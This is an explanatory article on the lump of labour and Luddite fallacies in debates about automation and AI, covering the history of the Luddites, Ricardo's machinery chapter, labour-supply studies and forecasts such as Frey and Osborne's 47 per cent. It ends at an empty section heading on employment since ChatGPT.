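# The lump of labour and Luddite fallacies in the debate about AI and jobs

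## What the two labels mean and where they came from

The lump of labour fallacy is the mistaken belief that the amount of work in an economy is fixed, so that any work one person or machine takes on leaves less for others. The Luddite fallacy is the belief, which most economists consider mistaken, that labour-saving technology causes lasting unemployment across the economy. Both names are old, and economists in 2026 still use them when people worry about artificial intelligence.

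The standard reply to both beliefs is that machines make goods cheaper, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things, and that this spending creates work elsewhere. Those who give this reply usually allow for some disruption in the meantime. Economics Help's *The Luddite Fallacy*, a textbook-style account, accepts that new technology may cause temporary unemployment but denies that it raises the long-term rate.

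The two beliefs are distinct, though easily confused. Anyone who thinks the amount of work is fixed must also think that a labour-saving machine destroys jobs for good, unless people shorten their hours. But a person can accept that there is always more work to do and still expect machines to harm workers permanently, perhaps because machines will do the new work too, or because the people who want more goods will have lost the income to buy them. Showing that the amount of work is not fixed therefore removes only one argument for the Luddite conclusion.

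The Luddite fallacy, as economists define it, concerns unemployment rather than lost wages. A skilled knitter who loses his trade and takes labouring work at half the pay still counts as employed, so a low unemployment rate is no evidence that he was unharmed. Something like this may have happened to many British workers during industrialisation.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who almost certainly never existed. War with France had closed export markets, poor harvests had pushed up food prices, and unemployment was rising.

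In Nottinghamshire, where the breaking began, the quarrel was mostly about pay. Knitters there rented their stocking frames and earned piece rates from hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, traces the trouble to falling rates, an influx of cheaper labour, and "cut-ups", inferior stockings sewn from flat cloth made on wide frames. Knitters had long used wide frames without dispute to make pantaloons, but they objected to using them for stockings. In March 1811 a crowd broke fifty frames at the village of Arnold. Later that month the hosiers resolved to recommend the old prices for properly made stockings, and the agreement seems to have held through the summer.

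In February 1812, a Nottingham magistrate told the Home Office that in many places a fifth of the frame workers had been out of work before the trouble started, that some hosiers had taken the chance to cut rates, and that resentment against those hosiers was still the main motive for breaking frames. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces his letter beside a reward poster about five broken frames. The operators of those frames swore they had earned the full rate, so the breakers did not always choose their targets by the rate paid.

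Further north, workers objected to the machines themselves. Cloth dressers in the West Riding of Yorkshire attacked the shearing frames that finished woollen cloth, because they feared for their jobs. A manufacturer in Stockport received a letter threatening to destroy his dressing machines and steam looms.

The government responded by sending about 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur* recounts that the penalty for machine-breaking had been transportation to the colonies since 1721, and that the Frame Breaking Act of 1812 changed it to death. A special commission sat at York in January 1813, after which 17 men were hanged, according to the National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. The main wave of attacks had ended by then, partly because trade had improved, but scattered attacks continued until 1816.

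The economists' reply was already circulating in March 1812, when someone signing himself "An Old Weaver" told the weavers of Manchester, in a handbill that The National Archives also reproduce, that cheap thread meant more cloth sold and therefore more work at the loom. He claimed that machinery had quadrupled the number of spinners and weavers, since even small children could now earn their keep. He admitted that "here and there one man has less employment" but asked what right the few had to complain when everyone else gained.

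The phrase "Luddite fallacy" came much later, and who coined it is unclear. For more than a century "Luddite" meant only the machine-breakers. The etymology site Wordorigins' entry *Luddite* (2025) dates the wider sense, an opponent of new technology in general, to the late 1940s. In 1947, for example, the *Washington Post* complained of a "modern variant of Luddism" when the head of the American musicians' union campaigned against jukeboxes. The phrase in its present meaning therefore probably dates from the later twentieth century. In the 1970s, according to Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater*, teachers at MIT taught the young Larry Summers, later US Treasury secretary, to dismiss the "idiot Luddites".

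### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, came to think the workers were partly right. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, retracting his earlier opinion of machinery.

Ricardo had believed that machines benefited every class. He had reasoned that if an invention lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many, the stocking trade will dismiss some of its workers. But the owner of the capital that paid them still wants to use it, and since human wants have no limit, he will hire the same amount of labour to make something else. Wages hold up and goods get cheaper. Ricardo now wrote that he had been wrong to suppose that a country's gross income must grow whenever its net income does. Net income goes to landlords and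 capitalists. Gross income is the whole output, including the food and clothing that support the workers, and he thought the number of people in work depends on gross income.

His example is a capitalist with £20,000 who both farms and manufactures necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends the other £13,000 each year on wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000, a profit of 10 per cent on his £20,000. Then he has half of his men spend a year building a machine.

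| | Wages | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | £13,000 | Goods worth £15,000 | £2,000 |
| While half the men build it | £13,000 | Goods worth £7,500 and a machine worth £7,500 | £2,000 |
| Afterwards | £5,500 | Goods worth £7,500 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year the capitalist is no poorer, since the machine is worth as much as the goods he went without. But only £7,500 of his year's output is in goods, and after he takes his £2,000 profit, £5,500 is left to pay wages. After that, the machine and the smaller workforce need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace the £5,500 and give him the same profit as before. He has no reason to object to total output halving, because his profit is unchanged. But the workers whom the missing £7,500 used to employ lose their jobs.

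Profit stays level in this example, but it rises in a version Ricardo gave in a June 1821 letter to the economist John Ramsay McCulloch. A clothier makes 10,000 yards of cloth at £2 a yard, pays out 9,000 yards' worth in wages and keeps 1,000 yards, worth £2,000, as profit. With a machine he makes only 3,000 yards but keeps 1,500 of them. The price falls to £1 10s a yard, yet his profit rises to £2,250. At most 1,500 yards are left to pay labour, down from 9,000.

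Ricardo concluded that the labouring class's opinion of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error", but he heavily qualified this conclusion. He had imagined a machine introduced suddenly, whereas he thought real inventions came gradually and mostly used new savings, not the capital that already paid wages. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and they would in time use those savings to hire people, until the demand for labour was as great as before. He also argued that a country should not discourage machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. Even so, he expected the demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital.

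McCulloch was appalled, and wrote back that if Ricardo's reasoning was sound, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute book". He made better objections too. He argued that nobody builds a machine unless it makes goods cheaper, and he could not see how output could shrink without prices rising. He also asked whether such a fall in output had ever happened, and Ricardo replied with more arithmetic but no actual case. The dispute continued after Ricardo's death. By 1830 Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, had classed Ricardo's example as one of two exceptions to the rule that machinery does not lower wages in general, while McCulloch still maintained that machinery had no tendency to reduce the demand for labour.

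The mechanism depends on the wages fund, the idea that wages come out of a stock of goods employers have saved beforehand, which economists abandoned later in the century. The logical point, that an invention can be profitable for its owner without raising the demand for labour, holds up better. Ricardo made it without assuming a lump of labour. He told McCulloch that "the inclination to consume is unlimited" but that demand falls when people lack the means to buy. He also wrote, on 30 June 1821, that if machines could do all the work that labour does, there would be no demand for labour, and only people with the capital to buy or hire a machine could consume anything.

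### Schloss and the washer-maker

The lump of labour got its name seventy years later, in an argument about piece-work, the practice of paying workers by output. David Schloss, a British investigator of wages, published an article in 1891 on why working men disliked piece-work, and reprinted the argument in *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*. He thought many of their reasons were good, because employers tended to cut the rate once men earned well on it and used the fastest worker to set the pace for everyone else.

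Schloss thought one reason was plainly mistaken. He described a dockyard worker who bored washers by machine and mistook a visitor for a trade union investigator. The man said he had been making about twice as many washers since going on to piece-work, and that he knew this was wrong: "I am taking away the work of another man." Schloss called the idea behind this remark "the theory of the Lump of Labour". It holds that there is a fixed amount of work to be done, and that each man should therefore do little, so as to spread it over everybody.

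Schloss said expressly that his argument had nothing to do with the length of the working day, and he favoured cutting it to eight hours. Yet the charge came to be used mainly against shorter hours. Tom Walker's *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* reconstructs this change and attributes much of it to John Rae's 1894 book on the eight-hour day. Rae supported the shorter day but denied that it would cure unemployment, since rested workers would get as much done as before. He also attacked the "economic fallacy" of restricting output. Employers' associations and newspapers took up his conclusion. In 1900 Charles Buxton Going, an American engineering editor, still conceded that hours might be cut without anyone losing out, and he aimed the charge only at union limits on output. Writing as Sandwichman, Walker says that employers later lost their enthusiasm for piece rates, unions came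 to accept higher output, and the objection shifted to working hours. Textbooks from the 1920s onwards, including Paul Samuelson's, taught it to generations of students.

The charge covered people who feared machines from the start. Schloss himself compared the washer-maker's scruple to the popular objection to machinery, and asked whether anyone would give up the steam plough and scratch the ground with his fingers to make work for the unemployed. The idea is older than Schloss. In Angry Bear's *A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed*, Walker reports finding the title phrase in a 1780 pamphlet on machines in the cotton trade, attributed to Dorning Rasbotham.

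### Did anyone believe it?

Walker is a trade union shop steward, not an academic, as Angry Bear's *LOMPIGHEID* (2018) notes, and he has spent some twenty years on this question. His main complaint is that economists attribute a belief in a fixed amount of work to their opponents without showing that the opponents hold it. He cites a 1996 study of German work-sharing, the policy of cutting hours to spread jobs, in which the economist Jennifer Hunt attributed the case for the policy to a "wide-spread popular belief" but offered no evidence that the public reasoned this way. Campaigners had disowned the belief early. Tom Mann, a leader of the eight-hour movement, wanted to share out work while "disclaiming the fallacy", according to a contemporary account quoted by Ecological Headstand (2012). In Angry Bear's *The Nastiest Motives of Nasty People* (2018), Walker quotes a 2017 paper by Tito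 Boeri and others that still calls fixed work a "popular idea", though he is encouraged that it cites a 2007 publication of his. His article of that year, *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, questions whether the fallacy claim is authentic.

He also objects that dictionaries and economists disagree about why the belief is false. This objection is weaker, because a belief can be false for several reasons.

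The complaint is only half right about Victorian workmen. Ecological Headstand calls the washer-maker one of the very few individuals whose spoken words anyone has cited as evidence. But Schloss also quoted a warning in the rules of a Bradford labourers' union that men who did double work left other members "out of employment all the year round", and a union magazine's claim that a man who earned double on piece-work "robs his fellow of a week's employment". He also quoted a stevedore who told a royal commission that it would be better to share the labour and the wage with the men standing outside. Some workers did talk as if the amount of work were fixed. But they were talking about a dock or a building site, where the work on offer in a given week may well be close to fixed, and their unions often had to support members who were out of a job. Rationing effort in such a place can be sensible,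 and it doesn't require a theory of the national economy.

Walker has the stronger argument on working hours. He relies on Sydney Chapman, a British economist who argued in 1909 that long hours tire people and that a shorter day can therefore raise output per hour. Lower costs then lead to more sales and more jobs. This reasoning does not assume a fixed quantity of work, but one of Walker's own calculations does. He estimates that cutting the full-time week from 42 hours to 37.8 would lower each worker's output by 5.6 per cent and so require 5.9 per cent more full-time staff, a figure he reaches by holding total output constant. Critics of work-sharing accuse its advocates of making exactly that assumption. Walker uses it only as a step in a calculation and warns that overall employment would not rise by the full amount, but his example shows how easily the assumption can enter an estimate.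 Whether someone has committed the fallacy depends on the reasoning in the particular case, and a worried conclusion about jobs is not enough to show it.

### Keynes and the automation scares

John Maynard Keynes did not object to sharing out work. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) he described "technological unemployment" as a new disease, which arises when people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He distinguished it from unemployment caused by slumps, as his biographer Robert Skidelsky stresses in *Labour's Paradise Lost* (2012). He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", so he did not commit the Luddite fallacy as economists now define it.

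Beyond that phase, Keynes expected a shortage of work that nobody need regret. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He allowed that relative needs, which come from wanting to be ahead of one's neighbours, may be insatiable. But he thought absolute needs could be met, and that people would then prefer to spend their energies on something other than earning. Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would share the remaining work. Schloss's workmen also wanted to share out work, but Keynes started from a different premise, that work would run short because people had enough.

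Living standards have risen roughly as Keynes foresaw, but people have not yet decided that they have enough. The fifteen-hour week has not arrived, and a writer for Project Syndicate judges the prediction "far off the mark". That outcome supports the economists' claim that wants keep growing, but it does not address Ricardo's worry about who would have the money to satisfy them.

Fear that machines would take jobs returned twice in the following decades, both times when jobs were scarce. In January 1940, after ten years of high unemployment, President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the United States had to find jobs faster than invention could take them away, and war production soon provided those jobs. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy described full employment in an age of automation as the major domestic challenge of the decade, and two years later Congress set up a national commission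 on the subject. By the time the commission reported in 1966, unemployment had fallen below 4 per cent, and it attributed the earlier unemployment more to sluggish demand than to machines.

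## What happened when labour supply changed and when machines spread

If the amount of work in an economy were fixed, every extra worker would put somebody else out of a job, and early retirement or a shorter working week would open jobs for others. Economists have tested these predictions using events that changed the labour supply for reasons largely unrelated to demand for labour.

### Immigration

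In April 1980 Fidel Castro announced that Cubans could leave for the United States from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 people crossed to Florida in the next few months. Roughly half settled in Miami, whose labour force grew by 7 per cent. If the number of jobs in the city had been fixed, its unemployment rate would have risen by about six percentage points.

Card (1989), in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, used household surveys from 1979 to 1985 to compare Miami with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa-St Petersburg. Miami's unemployment rate rose from 5.0 per cent in April 1980 to 7.1 per cent in July, but the Florida and national rates followed a similar pattern. Card found virtually no effect on the wages of non-Cubans, even among those whose age and schooling predicted the lowest pay. He also did not find that the boatlift raised unemployment among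 less-skilled black workers. Their position worsened in 1982, which he attributed to the recession. Cuban unemployment was about three points above its usual pattern in 1980 and 1981, which could simply mean that a fifth of the new arrivals were still looking for work.

Card warned against generalising from Miami, which had taken in immigrants for two decades and had clothing factories and service businesses ready to employ them. Some people who would otherwise have moved there also seem to have stayed away. By 1986 the county's population was about what forecasters had projected before the boatlift under their low-growth assumption, so the lasting addition to the workforce was probably smaller than 7 per cent.

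In 2017 Borjas, in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, objected that Card had not looked closely enough at the workers most exposed. About 60 per cent of the arrivals had not finished high school, and they increased the number of such workers in Miami by 18 per cent. Borjas found that wages for non-Hispanic men in Miami aged 25 to 59 without a high school diploma fell by 10 to 30 per cent relative to other cities, before recovering by 1990. He also noted that Card had chosen his comparison cities partly for their employment growth after 1980, which could hide some of the damage. But the survey Borjas mainly relied on included only about 20 such men in Miami each year.

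With so few men, a change in who answers the survey can look like a change in pay. Clemens and Hunt (2017), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, found that the black share of Borjas's Miami sample roughly tripled between the 1979 and 1985 surveys. Black men without a diploma earned less than other men without one, so the average would have fallen even if nobody's wage had changed. They suggest that the additional black men were partly Haitians, who also arrived in large numbers in 1980, and partly poor residents whom the Census Bureau had previously missed. After adjusting for race, they concluded that the evidence fits a wage fall of 2 to 8 per cent, or none. Peri and Yasenov (2015), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, had found no significant fall. They used a larger group of non-Cuban dropouts and compared Miami with a weighted mix of cities that matched its earlier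 trends. Borjas replied to Clemens and Hunt that the timing of the wage decline does not fit their explanation.

The dispute over wages may never be settled, because nobody can go back and interview more people. That dispute matters less for the lump of labour, which is a claim about the amount of work. Clemens and Hunt note that none of the rival studies detected any effect on native unemployment.

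One reason is that the Cubans were customers as well as workers. Bodvarsson, Van den Berg and Lewer (2008), in *Measuring Immigration's Effects on Labor Demand*, studied workers in nine retail labour markets and retail spending, both in Miami and in Card's four comparison cities. They separated two effects on native wages: competition from the arrivals and the arrivals' spending in local shops. In the working-paper version, Bodvarsson and colleagues concluded that the effect of the spending offset that of the competition.

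### Early retirement

In September 1981 the French prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, asked older workers in Lille to retire at 55 "in order to provide jobs for your sons and daughters". Britain's Job Release Scheme, which began in 1977, had the same purpose. In *Introduction and Summary*, the opening chapter of a study of twelve rich countries, Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2010) asked whether such policies had worked. They looked especially at reforms that rising youth unemployment could not have prompted.

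In 1979 Denmark introduced a benefit that let people retire early, and between 1978 and 1983 the employment rate of men aged 61 to 65 fell by almost 23 percentage points. Youth employment fell by about 4 points and youth unemployment rose by about 4, whereas youth employment should have risen if the number of jobs were fixed. In Germany, a 1972 law allowed retirement on a full pension at 63 for men and 60 for women. Over the next four years the employment rate of people aged 55 to 64 fell by 7 points, and that of people aged 20 to 24 fell by 2. When Germany later reduced the incentive to retire, the older group's rate rose by at least 9 points with no loss of youth employment.

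The Danish and German episodes both spanned an oil shock and a recession, which would have hurt young people's employment whatever older workers did. Gruber and colleagues tried to remove such influences by adjusting for national output, its growth and the size of manufacturing, and their conclusion held. When they pooled all twelve countries with those controls, a one-point rise in the older group's employment rate went with a rise of between 0.54 and 0.91 points in the rate for people aged 20 to 24. That rise is probably too large to be caused by older people working. More likely, good years raised employment at every age in ways the controls missed. The results are therefore strong evidence against one-for-one displacement, but only weak evidence that older workers create jobs for younger ones.

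The same chapter mentions a much bigger change in labour supply. Between 1960 and 2007 the number of women in the US labour force grew by almost 48 million, while men's employment rate changed little. Across the twelve countries, men's employment fell least, on average, where women's had risen most.

Individual firms can behave differently from whole economies. In 2011 Italy abruptly raised its retirement age, which kept many older workers in their jobs. Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen (2021) found that these workers seemed to displace others, more often the middle-aged than the young, though the firms most affected had been shrinking before the reform. Carta, D'Amuri and Von Wachter's *Workforce Aging, Pension Reforms, and Firm Outcomes* also studied Italian firms but found the opposite, that those that had to keep more older workers also employed more younger ones. Even if Boeri and colleagues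 are right, a firm with a fixed wage budget can turn away a young applicant whom another firm then hires.

### Shorter hours

From 1985, West German unions negotiated cuts in the standard working week, industry by industry, to create jobs. Because some industries cut hours sooner and further than others, Jennifer Hunt could compare them. In the working-paper version of *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, which covers 1984 to 1989, she estimated that a one-hour cut raised employment by 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If firms had needed a fixed number of hours, a one-hour cut from a 40-hour week would have raised employment by about 2.5 per cent. Instead, total hours worked fell by 2 to 3 per cent.

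In the published version, Hunt (1999) extended the period to 1994 and found that the small gain disappeared and that work-sharing may even have reduced employment. She also confirmed the unions' claim that hourly pay had risen enough to make up for the lost hours. The higher hourly pay gave employers a reason to hire fewer people.

In 1982 France lowered the standard working week by law from 40 hours to 39. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz, in *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (2002), compared people who had been working 40 hours with people already on shorter weeks. The first group were more likely to lose their jobs, with estimated losses of 2 to 4 per cent of the jobs affected. Many of those who lost their jobs were on the minimum wage.

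By 1998, France and Italy were both proposing a 35-hour week to raise employment (Hunt 1998). The French law applied to larger firms first, so Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá could use small firms as a comparison in *The 35-Hour Workweek in France* (2008). They found more movement between jobs but no overall gain in employment. The French labour ministry's statisticians had credited the policy with about 350,000 jobs, but the government had also cut employers' payroll charges, which could have created jobs without any change in hours.

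These studies are evidence against the idea that cutting each worker's hours frees up the same number of hours for other workers. They are less informative about cutting hours and pay in proportion, which neither country really tried. They are also not evidence against a shorter week that people want for its own sake.

### Why machines are a harder case

An immigrant, or a pensioner who goes back to work, earns a wage and spends it. When a machine does the work instead, the demand for labour depends on what its owner and the customers do with the money it saves. This was Ricardo's worry, and evidence from Miami's shops cannot settle it. The changes in labour supply were also limited in size and kind. The Cubans who came to Miami competed for some jobs much more than for others, and earlier immigrants could move up into better ones. The history of mechanisation is the best evidence on whether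 machines leave people with other jobs to move into.

The economist David Autor gave the best-known interpretation of that history in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Most jobs combine several tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. The rest often become more valuable, because they are still needed to finish a product that is now cheaper to make. A builder with a mechanical digger shifts far more earth than one with a shovel, so skill in planning and finishing the job is worth more. In Autor's terms, machines substitute for labour in some tasks and complement it in others, and he thought commentators overstated the substitution and neglected the complementarity.

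In Autor's account, machines help workers whose tasks they complement and hurt those whose tasks they replace. If newcomers can easily learn the complemented tasks, competition holds wages down. Much also depends on how customers respond to lower prices.

Farming is a case where customers buy only a little more when prices fall. In 1900, 41 per cent of American workers were in agriculture, and by 2000 only 2 per cent were. Food became much cheaper to produce, but people can eat only so much, so farms needed fewer workers. As incomes rose, people spent more on manufactured goods, health care, travel and other things, and employment grew in those industries. Work did not run out, but the displaced farmhands were not necessarily the people who got the new jobs.

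Bank tellers became the optimists' most popular example. Autor, using research by the economist James Bessen, noted that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Yet the number of tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Deregulation also encouraged banks to expand. Tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and cards.

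By 2023 the number of tellers in the United States had fallen to about 350,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected it to keep falling. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks, but customers still visited branches. Online and mobile banking then removed many of the reasons to visit, and banks closed branches. Autor's mechanism was real, but it lasted only while customers wanted tellers' other services. Even before the decline, tellers were a shrinking share of the workforce, since their number grew by only a tenth between 1980 and 2010 while total US employment grew by about 40 per cent.

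### Wages in the industrial revolution

Wages can also lag behind output even when employment does not fall. Robert Allen, an economic historian, estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Over the following sixty years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

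Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce. The rate of profit roughly doubled, and profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of wages and land rents. Because capitalists did most of the saving, those profits eventually paid for enough machinery and buildings to raise the demand for labour, and wages began to keep pace. Ricardo published his chapter on machinery in the middle of this pause, and his prediction that the demand for labour would grow more slowly than capital fairly described what was happening at the time.

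Historians disagree about the size of the gap because it depends on how they measure the cost of living. Gregory Clark's figures show larger wage gains than the pessimists' figures do. But if Allen is roughly right, wages caught up too late to help many of the people who were harmed. Someone who started work in 1790 would have been dead or very old by then. The Old Weaver who defended machinery in 1812 did not foresee the power loom, which destroyed most of the hand-loom weavers' trade within a generation.

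### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), offer a way to explain why mechanisation helps workers in one period and hurts them in another. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or capital. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines. Taken alone, this displacement effect lowers both the demand for labour and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work.

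Two effects counteract displacement. The productivity effect occurs when cheaper production raises output and spending, which increases demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. The reinstatement effect occurs when new technology creates tasks in which people have the advantage, such as programming or maintaining the machines. Only reinstatement directly reverses displacement. The productivity effect can raise wages, but it cannot restore the labour share lost to displacement.

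The effect of a machine on workers depends heavily on how much money it saves. Suppose a firm pays a worker $20 for a task. If a machine does it for $2, the firm or its customers have $18 to spend on other things. If the machine costs $19, the worker loses just as much work but the saving is only $1. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind "so-so" technologies, and consider them more dangerous to workers than brilliant ones. Self-service checkouts are a common example.

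They measured these effects using data on US industries. Nobody keeps a list of all the tasks in an economy, so they inferred changes in tasks from each industry's labour share, after allowing for changes in wages and the cost of capital. They counted a fall as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by about 0.47 per cent, almost offsetting the loss. Total pay per head of population grew by about 2.5 per cent a year, roughly in line with productivity. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement sped up to about 0.70 per cent a year while reinstatement slowed to about 0.35 per cent, a difference of about 10 per cent of labour demand over the thirty years. Productivity growth also slowed, and total pay per head grew by only about 1.3 per cent a year.

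The method is indirect. If an industry loses old tasks and gains new ones in the same few years, it captures only the net change, so both effects may be larger than the estimates. It would also count a fall in labour share as displacement when the cause was a firm gaining market power and raising its prices. Still, the comparison undermines the assumption that new work appears automatically. For four decades new tasks replaced the old ones almost exactly, but over the next three decades they replaced only about half. The framework gives no reason to treat the first period as normal and the second as an exception. Mass unemployment did not follow, however. The US unemployment rate was below 5 per cent in 2017, and workers were harmed mainly through slower growth in pay.

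Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, dispute the assumption that a falling labour share is bad for wages. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so if automation lowers the share by 1 per cent but raises output per worker by 3 per cent, the wage rises by about 2 per cent. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. Automation that reduces the labour share raises the wage if the share is above that level and lowers the wage if it is below.

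They then estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all above that point. In the American data, a 1 per cent fall in the labour share goes with a rise of about 2.4 per cent in the average wage, and the falling share accounts for about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. General productivity growth and more capital per worker explain most of the rest. In the other countries, the labour share rose slightly after 1995, and they estimate that the rise reduced wage growth by about 6 per cent.

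Autor and Kausik's theorem is more secure than their estimates. The effect in their formula depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so it changes with the unit used to measure capital. They use dollars for the United States. Using thousands of dollars would make the logarithm negative and would probably reverse the result, which should not happen with a real economic effect. Autor and Kausik point out that their analysis assumes competition and a labour share that falls because of innovation or investment. They would expect wages to fall where firms have used market power to reduce that share. Their result also concerns the average wage, which can rise while pay falls in particular industries, and they expect a lower labour share to widen inequality because so few people own much capital.

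## Forecasts of mass job loss and employment data up to late 2026

Earlier machines left people other work to move into, and the record of mechanisation is reassuring about AI only if AI does the same. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubted in 1983 that computers would. He expected the role of humans as the most important factor of production to diminish, just as tractors had reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming.

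### Leontief's horses

The number of horses in the United States grew during the early industrial age. According to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the country had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840. Railways had taken over long journeys, but horses were still needed to carry goods to and from stations and to plough many more farms. Then engines became good enough to pull ploughs and wagons, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

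The comparison assumes that people will run out of tasks as horses did. A horse could do little work except pulling and carrying, so one good substitute was enough to replace it. Leontief thought computers could do the same to people because a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. The comparison is less apt for population size, because farmers bred fewer horses once they needed fewer, whereas a fall in demand for human labour would lead to unemployment or low pay, possibly too low to live on.

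Economists usually reply that people, unlike horses, can change occupation. American farmhands, or at least their children, moved into factories and offices. This reply works for tractors, but it fails if machines can also do the jobs people would move to, which is the case Leontief had in mind.

The other common replies concern income more than work. People can own capital and may gain from the machines that replace them, but the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares. People can also vote for taxes and transfers, which would give them money but not jobs. Finally, people are customers, so firms would seem to need them. But horses were large consumers too. Around 1915, about a quarter of US cropland grew their feed. They ate at their owners' expense, and their consumption did not protect them. Ricardo worried that the same would be true of workers without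 wages.

Leontief gave no date for his forecast, so it is hard to test. About 101 million Americans had jobs in 1983. In October 2026 the number was 163.6 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). He and Faye Duchin were more precise in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), which estimated that by 2000 automation would let the United States produce the same goods with about a tenth less labour. Like Walker's calculation about the shorter week, this estimate of labour saved held output constant, but the economy went on to produce far more goods.

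### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Their paper, *The Future of Employment*, became the most quoted forecast of its kind.

Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations that the US government describes in detail. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled the 70 they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Frey and Osborne then picked nine characteristics that they expected to make work hard to automate, including manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations to estimate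 how the probability of a 1 varied with an occupation's scores on these characteristics, then used it to give all 702 occupations a probability.

The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7, not a prediction that 47 per cent of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically possible. They left out whether automation would be profitable or legal, and what new jobs might appear. If the experts misjudged what would be hard to automate when they labelled the 70 occupations, the classifier's estimates for the other occupations would reflect the same mistake.

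Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but in a survey of adults' work only 24 per cent of such clerks could do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Using the tasks that individual workers reported, Arntz and her colleagues put the share of jobs at high risk at 9 per cent, both in the United States and on average across 21 rich countries. In a 2017 follow-up, using the same American data for both estimates, they found a share of 38 per cent when they looked only at occupations and 9 per cent when they allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation.

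Their estimate depends on the one it corrects, because they started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and kept the 0.7 cut-off. They also treated dealing with people as a strong protection against automation, which was more plausible before chatbots began answering customers.

Neither figure was a forecast of employment, so neither can be checked directly against employment data, but the ranking of occupations can. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did this for 21 countries in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). From about 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and by 18 per cent in low-risk ones. Total employment rose in every country, and it rose faster in those that had started with more jobs at risk. The ranking therefore had some value, but the jobs at risk mostly grew slowly rather than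 vanishing.

Frey and Osborne gave software developers who write applications a 4 per cent chance of automation, and lawyers slightly less, partly because they considered originality and persuasion hard for computers. Since the arrival of generative AI, both occupations have appeared on researchers' lists of those most exposed to chatbots.

### Radiologists

Radiology is the standard example of a forecast that was roughly right about AI's ability to do a task but wrong about what would happen to the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that neural networks would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

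Software can now read many kinds of scan, and US regulators have cleared hundreds of such products. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and the average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Deena Mousa, who reported these figures in the magazine *Works in Progress*, gave several reasons why radiologists are still in demand. Many products detect only one condition and do worse on scans from hospitals that did not supply their training data. Insurers and regulators are wary of diagnosis without a doctor. One study found that radiologists spend only about 36 per cent of their time on images, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

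Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right about the direction. Radiologists' other tasks protect their jobs as long as software cannot do those tasks and hospitals want a person to do them. Bank tellers' other tasks protected their jobs in the same way until online banking arrived.

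### Employment since ChatGPT

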